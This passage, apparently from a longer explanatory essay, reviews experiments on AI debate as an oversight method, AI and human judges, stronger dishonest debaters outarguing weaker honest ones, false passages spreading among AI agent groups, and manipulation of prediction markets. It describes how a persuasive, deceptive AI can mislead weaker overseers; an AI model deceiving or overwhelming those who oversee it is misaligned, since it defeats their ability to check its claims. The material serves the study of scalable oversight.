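| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), even after correction for multiple tests. Judges' accuracy hardly changed after consultancy, but their confidence rose by 16 points.

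The opponent's main effect was to stop judges from being talked out of a correct answer, which is the protection the director wants from the haulier's friend. Only 4 of the 38 judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Of the judges who began with the wrong answer, 35 percent switched to the right one after a debate and 41 percent after a consultancy.

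The groups were small, and the gap in final accuracy between the two conditions could easily be due to chance. The judges who read debates also had more room to improve, because they began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even after a debate, more than four in ten judges were wrong. Accuracy was much lower than in the story experiments, perhaps because these debaters had no certified passages to show and could each assert whatever suited their side.

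After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group of 89 judges about a different statement on the same topic. For example, a judge convinced by a debate about airline policy that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about an accident involving one. These judges were right 58.4 percent of the time, up from 50.6 percent on the original statement, but this increase could also be due to chance.

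AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows how accurate six of them were before and after reading a debate.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so a debate could add little to what they knew and could still confuse them. Khan and colleagues' AI judges had never seen the story, so they had more to gain from a debate. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

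In another condition, Carro and colleagues told models which general view to hold, so that about half started out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved partly like the human judges. When it started with the right view, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent after debate but fell from 92 to 75 percent after consultancy. When it started with the wrong view, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after debate and rose from 11 to 21 percent after consultancy. After debate, then, the model tended to keep its starting view, whether right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong starting view more often, and its accuracy in those cases rose from 4 to 20 percent after debate. The researchers told the models both to speak from the assigned view and to revise it for a good enough reason, so some of these differences may only reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

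### Adding more judges

A single judge is still often wrong after a debate, so the director might ask several people to judge it. Carro and colleagues compared juries that vote to juries that discuss the debate.

The human votes were calculated from existing data. People who had read the same debate in three of the experiments were sorted afterwards into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both improvements from before to after the debate were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

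The 65.3 percent figure is the highest for human judges in the study, but most of the 19-point rise came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59 percent of people were right after reading the debate. Majority voting in groups of three raised that to about 63 percent, almost exactly what Condorcet's formula gives for independent voters with that accuracy. Weighting the votes by confidence added about three more points, but that was only two more correct verdicts among 72 groups.

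Among people who had read a debate, those who ended up at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall. A director could therefore act on confident verdicts and gather more evidence about the rest. The same rule would be dangerous after a consultancy, because a lone persuader raises confidence without raising accuracy.

In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then joined a chat room of two to four jurors, where a neutral coordinator kept the discussion going for three to ten minutes. Their individual accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after the debate and was 62.2 percent after the discussion. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

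Discussion didn't improve the jurors' judgments in this experiment, whereas in Buenos Aires a minute's talk had greatly improved people's numerical estimates. The jurors had all just read the same arguments, so they had few new facts to give each other, and choosing between two statements leaves less to work out together than estimating the height of a tower. The experiment doesn't establish that voting works better than discussion, because the voting figures count groups and the discussion figures count individuals.

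Debating and then voting didn't reliably improve the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and when the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. As in other AI groups, jurors in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not they were right. Panels of seven mixed models, with different invented personal backgrounds, improved from 58 to 64 percent after discussion. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so either could have caused the gain, and they didn't test voting in mixed panels.

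### When the persuader is the better debater

In most of these experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model or people with similar training. The director, however, faces an advisor who argues better than whoever opposes him.

Khan and colleagues did match unequal debaters, in a tournament among 20 versions of four models. They rated the debaters as chess players are rated, on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the opponent's rating with the right answer is R, and the persuader's rating with the wrong answer is W, the judge should choose correctly with probability

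1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400)).

| Persuader's lead, W − R | Judge chooses correctly |
|---|---|
| −200 | 76% |
| −100 | 64% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |

Debaters generally had higher ratings when they defended the right answer. Suppose that defending the right answer adds 150 points to a debater's rating. An honest opponent who is as skilled as the persuader then wins 70 percent of the time. If the persuader is 300 points more skilled, he leads by 150 points even when defending the wrong answer. The honest opponent then wins only 30 percent of the time, so the director's verdict is right less often than a coin toss.

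More persuasive models in the tournament gained more from arguing for the truth, as measured by the gap between each model's own honest and dishonest ratings. This suggests that a strong honest debater has a large advantage over an equally strong dishonest one, but it gives no reason to expect that a weak honest debater can hold off a strong dishonest one.

An opponent may also need a minimum level of ability, since the critics in Elasky and colleagues' paper helped only when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate. Debate worked better than the other three games at any given difference in strength, but all four worked less well as that difference grew.

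Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, deliberately made the debate unequal. One debater received the correct answer to a question and explained it in a neutral tone. The other received a common misconception, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer, and defended it forcefully without admitting any doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A judge read both arguments and chose between them. The same model played all three roles, and Agarwal and Khanna repeated the test with five small open models.

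They weighted each mistake by the judge's confidence, so their error rate is the total confidence in wrong verdicts divided by the total confidence in all verdicts. If three verdicts in ten are wrong, and the judge is 90 percent confident in those and 60 percent in the others, the rate is 2.7/6.9, or 39 percent, instead of the unweighted 30 percent. This suits the director's situation, because she is more likely to act on an error she feels sure about.

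Even small models argued well enough to make the judge choose the false answer, often with high confidence. Most judges did best when both answers were 90 to 120 words long. Very short answers may give too little detail to tell them apart, and long ones made errors more likely again for some of the models. The study never let the truthful side reply, so it can't show how much a rebuttal would have helped. It does show that a judge can see the correct answer and still choose a more forceful false one.

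A weak opponent may do harm if the director overrates him, because without him she would have known to check the persuader's claims herself. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges trust a debater's claim more when his opponent has failed to refute it. Suppose half of the persuader's claims are false, and the director thinks the opponent would expose 80 percent of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, she would expect 50 true and 10 false ones to go unchallenged, so she would be 83 percent confident in any unchallenged claim. If the opponent actually exposes only 20 percent, 40 false claims go unchallenged and her confidence should be 56 percent.

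The AI's speed makes the mismatch worse. After coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters made 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. If an AI persuader makes 37 claims, an opponent who can answer five will leave more than thirty unanswered. Those experiments never put a human debater against the AI in front of a judge, but they suggest that limiting the AI's length and pace could help. With a human debater's length and pace, the AI was no more persuasive than the best human debaters.

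The debate experiments had such limits. Khan and colleagues gave each debater 150 words per round, and Carro and colleagues gave each 100, so their results apply to a persuader who cannot overwhelm his opponent with material. The director can set a similar limit by giving both advocates two pages and the same deadline. She can also offset a difference in skill by having the two men swap sides and argue again. If the haulier's friend wins both times, she will know that she is responding to him rather than to the evidence.

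### A persuader who tells only the truth

Some experiments come close to a contest in which nobody can lie. Khan and colleagues mention a 2019 system by Perez and colleagues in which debaters could only select statements from a text. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the dishonest side won up to 26 percent of the time, although it couldn't alter any pixels. The two sides were equally matched, so a dishonest side that was better at choosing which pixels to show could probably win more often.

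Human consultants could lie in their own words but couldn't fake a certified quotation. They showed the judge more of the story per round than debaters did, but most of their successes depended on withholding a passage. A judge who sees many genuine quotations can easily think she has seen the important ones.

An opponent who knows the file well can answer this kind of persuader even if he speaks poorly. A hesitant engineer can answer the haulier's friend by showing the director the diver's report. But he has to know that the report exists, and the honest debaters in Michael and colleagues' study often missed evidence in a story of a few thousand words. The director also has to notice the evidence. In 38 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had overlooked it.

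## How much can one misleading voice move a panel or a market?

If the director has no one skilled enough to rebut the persuader, she can still limit his influence by combining her advisors' judgments with a rule that gives any one opinion little weight. How much this helps depends on the rule and on whether he can talk to the other advisors before they give their judgments.

### One answer among ten

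Suppose the director asks ten advisors how likely the bridge repairs are to run over budget. Nine say 30 percent. The tenth wants her to cancel the repairs, so he says 100 percent. In a second version, he first talks to the other nine and persuades each of them to say 40 percent.

| Answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Nine say 30, one says 100 | 37 | 30 |
| Nine say 40, one says 100 | 46 | 40 |

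His own answer raises the average by 7 points and does not change the median. His conversations then add 9 points to the average and 10 to the median. The median therefore protects the director from one person's extreme answer, but not from that person's influence on the other answers.

Statisticians measure this kind of protection by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the answers that someone must control to push the result as far as he likes. For an average, one answer is enough, however many advisors there are. If nine advisors put the cost of the repairs at £4 million, the tenth can bring the average to £10 million by writing £64 million. (He has less room with probabilities, because no answer can go above 100 percent. One advisor in ten can change the average by at most ten points.)

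The median has a breakdown point of one half, so it stays within the range of the honest advisors' answers as long as they are the majority. It can still move a long way inside that range. If six honest advisors say 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, their median is 35 percent. Adding four misleading advisors who all say 100 percent raises it to 55 percent.

The drawback is that taking the median also discarded the estimate of the man who wrote 17 percent because he had read the diver's report. The director can't tell from the figures alone whether a lone high one comes from a liar or from the only advisor who knows something, so the director has to ask that advisor for his reasons.

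A vote has the same breakdown point as the median, but a single biased vote can do a lot of harm before that point. Suppose keeping the bridge open is the wrong choice and each honest advisor independently sees this 60 percent of the time, while the haulier's friend always votes to keep it open.

| Panel of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest advisors | 68.3% |
| Four honest advisors and the persuader | 47.5% |
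| Three honest advisors, the persuader and one colleague he has won over | 21.6% |

One vote matters this much because advisors who are only slightly better than a coin toss often split evenly. If each honest advisor were right 80 percent of the time, the persuader would lower the panel's accuracy from 94 to 82 percent. A larger panel also helps. With nine advisors who are each right 60 percent of the time, replacing one with the persuader lowers accuracy from 73 to 59 percent.

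### A false passage in a group of AI agents

An advisor who has read something false can mislead colleagues in good faith. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using groups of three AI agents, all copies of one model. One, two or all three agents read a short passage that was relevant to the question but pointed to a wrong answer. The agents then held a mutual-revision debate and voted. None of them meant to deceive the others or knew that the passage might be false.

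The researchers compared the debate with a majority vote among three copies that never communicated, with the same number having read the passage as in the debate. Without this comparison, a debate with one misled agent can look robust because the other two outvote it, which they could do without talking. The researchers repeated the test with three models, on questions about common sense, moral judgment and facts.

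| Agents who read the false passage | Accuracy of debate compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| None | Almost always about the same |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral judgment |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better |

The gains in the bottom row held for two of the models on all three kinds of question. The third, Llama 3.3, gained on moral judgment and, when all three copies had read the passage, on factual questions, but debate left it about 7 points worse on common sense. When all three agents had read the passage, the group's accuracy even after debate was 16 to 45 points below that of a single agent that hadn't read it.

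So discussion helped most when most of the group had read the same false passage, which is when separate answers offer the least protection. One likely reason is that a passage doesn't fool every copy every time. A copy that resists it can tell the others why, but in a silent vote it would be outvoted. But a director rarely knows how many of her advisors have been misled.

The misled agent disagreed with a given colleague in 50 to 93 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 percent for an agent that hadn't read the passage, so it had many more chances to change somebody's mind. But when it disagreed, a colleague was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's, partly because other dissenters were usually right. The misled agent's answer caught on more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 percent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 percent). In some of the debates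 the last speaker's answer counted as the group's, so a misled agent in that position could decide the result alone.

Becker and colleagues also gave agents a true passage that supported the right answer. On the common-sense questions, informing one agent gave its group 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from informing all three, while misleading one agent did only 25 to 28 percent of the harm from misleading all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none. This is encouraging for a director who hopes that the one advisor with the diver's report will persuade the others.

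Groups corrected misled agents less often. In groups of five, only 10 to 36 percent of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. When honest majorities won, they did so mostly by outvoting the misled agents.

A warning helped more. The researchers added one sentence to the agents' instructions saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, this raised accuracy after a vote by up to 18 points, and it did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote, when the others had already stated their solutions, never raised accuracy. The director could give her advisors a similar warning about the inspection summary before they start work, although people may not respond as these models did.

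The debates probably overstate how much harm an ordinary false passage does. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two of the study's three models had both confirmed as misleading. On two of the three tests, the confirmed passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the others. Earlier research they cite found that an agent trying to mislead its peers can also compromise a group's answer.

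### Why a manipulator might improve a price

A persuader can move the price in a prediction market without convincing anyone. The haulier's friend can lower it by betting that the bridge will stand, and accept the loss to keep the bridge open. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that having such a person in the market can make the price more accurate.

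They adapted a standard model of trading in which people see the total of all orders but not who placed them or why. An informed trader can make money only if his orders are hidden among others that carry no information. If everyone knew that each purchase came from somebody who had read the diver's report, the price would jump before he could buy much. A manipulator's orders help hide the informed trader's because they also carry no information about the bridge.

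In the basic version of the model, N traders have each learned the truth, and the other orders look random. Each informed trader can expect a profit of

σᵥσᵤ / (√N (N + 1)),

where σᵥ measures how uncertain people were about the truth beforehand, and σᵤ measures how unpredictable the other orders are. The price then leaves 1/(N + 1) of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, unresolved. That second expression doesn't contain σᵤ. With a fixed number of informed traders, a manipulator therefore makes the price neither better nor worse, but he does make it more profitable to be informed.

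Suppose σᵥσᵤ is £100 in an ordinary market, and a manipulator doubles it to £200. Finding out the truth costs each trader £18 of time.

| Informed traders | Each earns, no manipulator | Each earns, with manipulator | Uncertainty left in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50.00 | £100.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | £23.60 | £47.10 | 1/3 |
| 3 | £14.40 | £28.90 | 1/4 |
| 4 | £10.00 | £20.00 | 1/5 |
| 5 | £7.50 | £14.90 | 1/6 |

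Without the manipulator, two traders find it worthwhile to investigate, and a third trader would lose money by doing so. The number rises to four when the manipulator is present. The uncertainty left in the price falls from a third to a fifth, and the manipulator's losses help pay for the research.

Hanson and Oprea assume that the other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. They may well know which way he leans, and if so, they allow for it. If they expect the haulier's friend to push the price down by 3 points, they treat the price as 3 points too low, and a push of that size has no effect. If he pushes it down by 5 points instead, the price ends up 2 points too low.

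Hanson makes the same distinction in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's behaviour is fixed. But he argues that prices should be more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know, because a market that expects manipulators attracts more informed traders. He adds that this isn't guaranteed, because the theory makes assumptions and the evidence doesn't cover every case.

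A director who opens one small market can't rely on good average results. In the earlier example she set the stakes, b, at £100 and decided to close the bridge if the risk was above 4 percent. Suppose the price has settled at the correct risk, 6 percent. The haulier's friend can keep the bridge open by pushing the price down to 3.9 percent. He gains £2.20 if the bridge stands and loses £43.10 if it fails, so he expects to lose about 51 pence. An honest trader who moves the price back to 6 percent can expect to gain the same 51 pence, which gives them little reason to check the market again.

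Both sums grow in proportion to b. If b is £10,000, the push would cost the haulier's friend about £51 on average and could cost him £4,308, while somebody else could expect to gain £51 by correcting it. The director can therefore buy protection by raising b. She could also close the market at a time he can't predict, since a push in the last minute leaves nobody time to correct it.

Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about profit or loss. They find that he does best by imitating a trader who has received very good news, varying which piece of news he pretends to have. To counter this, they propose limiting how far the price can change at one time. That limit would also hold back the honest advisor who wanted to move the price from 2 to 17 percent after reading the diver's report.

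### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter published a laboratory test of the theory in 2006. According to Hanson's blog post, that test and a second experiment both confirmed the prediction that manipulators could not make prices less accurate.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues studied a situation closer to the director's. Traders with private information exchanged simple assets, and outsiders with no information tried to forecast the assets' value from the prices alone. The prices captured only part of what the traders knew, but they significantly improved the outsiders' forecasts. The researchers then gave some traders a stake in what the outsiders would forecast, and found signs that these traders tried to manipulate the prices.

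Porter later helped run an experiment with the opposite result. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that single-minded, well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to aggregate information and mislead people who based forecasts on its prices.

The theory is consistent with both results. It assumes informed traders are willing and able to bet enough against the manipulator, but they may run out of money before he does. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in a computer simulation, that very wealthy, biased bettors shifted the price temporarily, in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other bettors followed the crowd and learned slowly.

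### Five-point pushes in 817 markets

Laboratory markets are small and short, and researchers who study a real attempt at manipulation can't know what the price would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided both problems by manipulating real markets at random. They used Manifold, a website with thousands of markets on politics, war, technology and sport. Its users bet in a currency that, at the time, they could convert into donations to charity.

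Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet until each market's price had risen by 5 percentage points in one group and fallen by 5 in another, and they left the third group alone. They then compared average prices in the first two groups, which the bets had set 10 points apart. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the bets.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share reversed |
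|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Some markets had settled by the sixtieth day, so their final prices depended on the actual outcomes. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points and the share reversed was 41 percent. By contrast, Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 racetrack experiment in which the effect of random bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But the experimenter cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and bettors who see similar races every week may agree more closely on what the odds should be.

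Some kinds of market corrected themselves faster. The table gives the share reversed after one week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| An above-average number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| An above-average number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
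| An above-average total volume of trade | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

"Above average" here means at or above the median. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, all five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicted. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, other traders had reversed only 37 percent of the push after a week.

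Their theory also explains why the price only partly recovers. Traders dislike risk, so each bets only a limited amount against a price they think is wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with eleven traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent. When they pushed the price from 50 to 55, it moved only about 40 percent of the way back. Traders may also treat the price as evidence. In the extreme case where they adopt it as their own belief, it doesn't move back at all. An outside forecast, such as one from Metaculus, gives them other evidence to use.

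These pushes were cheap, since Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. The markets were also small, with an average of 27 traders. They later repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, using 4-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. On each of the six days they measured, prices were higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down, although the gap shrank substantially. Neither experiment covered the largest markets, where moving a price costs far more. Rasooly and Rozzi think a push there might last longer, because it would also cost more to undo and might look better informed.

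The results contradict the common view that other traders quickly undo any manipulation, but they don't refute Hanson and Oprea, who claim that markets become more accurate when people *know* that manipulators may be present. Traders on Manifold had little reason to expect random five-point pushes, so few would have looked for them. Testing the claim in the field would mean comparing markets where traders were warned of possible manipulation with markets where they weren't. The results still give the director reason for caution, because her market would be small and quiet and would probably have no outside forecast to check it against.

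### Cases from 2024 to 2026

People have more reason to move these prices now that the prices attract attention. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* describes how market odds circulate in social media posts, cable news and campaign statements. Commentators can take a sharp rise as a sign that a candidate is gaining support, even if it reflects only somebody's trading. Mike Selig, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the US, has said the agency would consider action for manipulation against anyone who artificially drives up a price.

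It is hard to prove that a trader meant to move the odds. Before the 2024 presidential election, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that $30 million of bets on Donald Trump from a mysterious source had moved a popular market. The bets paid off when Trump won, but at the time nobody could have told from the price whether they came from a well-informed gambler or from someone trying to make Trump look like the favourite. In August 2026, Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* relayed an allegation, still unproven, that large bets on the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, might be meant to influence the odds.

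A persuader can also try to mislead the traders. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes a man who published a fake poll and was suspected of trying to profit from bets, which he denied. It also reports growing concern that others will use invented polls or viral campaigns to influence betting on the midterm elections. A fake poll can affect a market in the same way as a slanted inspection summary. If every trader believes it, none has a reason to correct the price.

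The best-documented case is different because traders changed the outcome itself so that their bets would win. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined a Polymarket contract that pays out according to Bitcoin's price after five minutes. When Polymarket introduced the contract, Bitcoin trading jumped at the moment of settlement, and large price reversals followed. French authorities are investigating whether someone also manipulated temperature readings to win bets. According to MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*, the French weather service found suspicious temperature spikes at a Paris airport that coincided with profitable bets.

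In these two cases the aim was apparently to win money, not to mislead a decision-maker. A market also becomes less informative when its traders control the outcome. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analysed a market with two traders who also vote on the result. If the second trader is likely enough to take part, the first sets the price at a fixed level that lets them share the profit and reveals very little of what she knows. This matters to the director if the engineers who bet on the bridge also decide when to repair it.

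*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market. Mere suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating anything. So if the price is correctly at 6 percent, the haulier's friend may be able to mislead the director just by claiming that somebody else has moved it.

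### Traders against talkers

In *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems* (2007), Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran compared a market with a meeting. They put 96 students into 24 groups of four and asked each group to predict how students would divide their purchases among five mobile phones that weren't yet on sale. Twelve groups discussed the question and agreed on an answer. The other twelve traded shares in the phones, taking turns to trade with a program that raised a share's price by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each sale.

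The phones had no sales figures yet, so the researchers judged the forecasts against an online survey of 134 people. Averaged over all twelve groups, both methods came close to the survey and ranked the phones correctly. But forecasts varied much more among the groups that talked, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the groups that traded. A typical trading group missed the survey result by 2.9 points, roughly half the error of a typical talking group. A firm usually holds only one meeting, so this consistency matters more to it than the average of twelve groups.

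Some of that consistency may come from the starting prices. Every phone began at $20, which stood for a 20 percent share, and unsure traders may have left the prices close to that. But a forecast of 20 percent for every phone would have missed the survey result by about 5 points on average. The traders did clearly better, so their trades added information. The talkers' error was about twice the traders', so they probably did no better than this uninformed guess.

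The students had written down their own estimates beforehand, and afterwards those who had talked in groups each named their group's most influential member. In groups that agreed on who that was, an extra 10 percent error in that person's own estimate went with about 6 percent more error in the group's. The average accuracy of all four members had no measurable relation to the group's accuracy. Members seem to have corrected one another's mistakes, but not those of the person they listened to most.

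In one exception, the group corrected its most influential member, who had made the worst forecast of anyone in the experiment, with an average error of 98 percent. Sprenger and colleagues left this case out of their calculation. This case suggests that an influential person does more damage with a plausible error than with an absurd one. The rest of the pattern comes from fewer than twelve groups, and the students named the influential member only after their group had settled on its answer, so some may have picked whoever had been closest to that answer.

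These influential members were simply wrong, and none had an interest in the result, as a persuader would. The traders were also allowed to talk to each other, so the experiment compared discussion alone with a market that allowed discussion.

Hanson discussed the same experiment in Overcoming Bias' *Talking Versus Trading*. He expected talking groups to do even worse if their members had interests to push, and markets' advantage to grow, because manipulation didn't seem to make market prices less accurate. The experiment didn't test this, and Rasooly and Rozzi's results make his reason look weaker. A reader of the post suggested another reason the talkers varied so much. The prize for talking went to the best of twelve groups, while each trader had to beat only three others, so the talkers had more reason to gamble on an unusual forecast.
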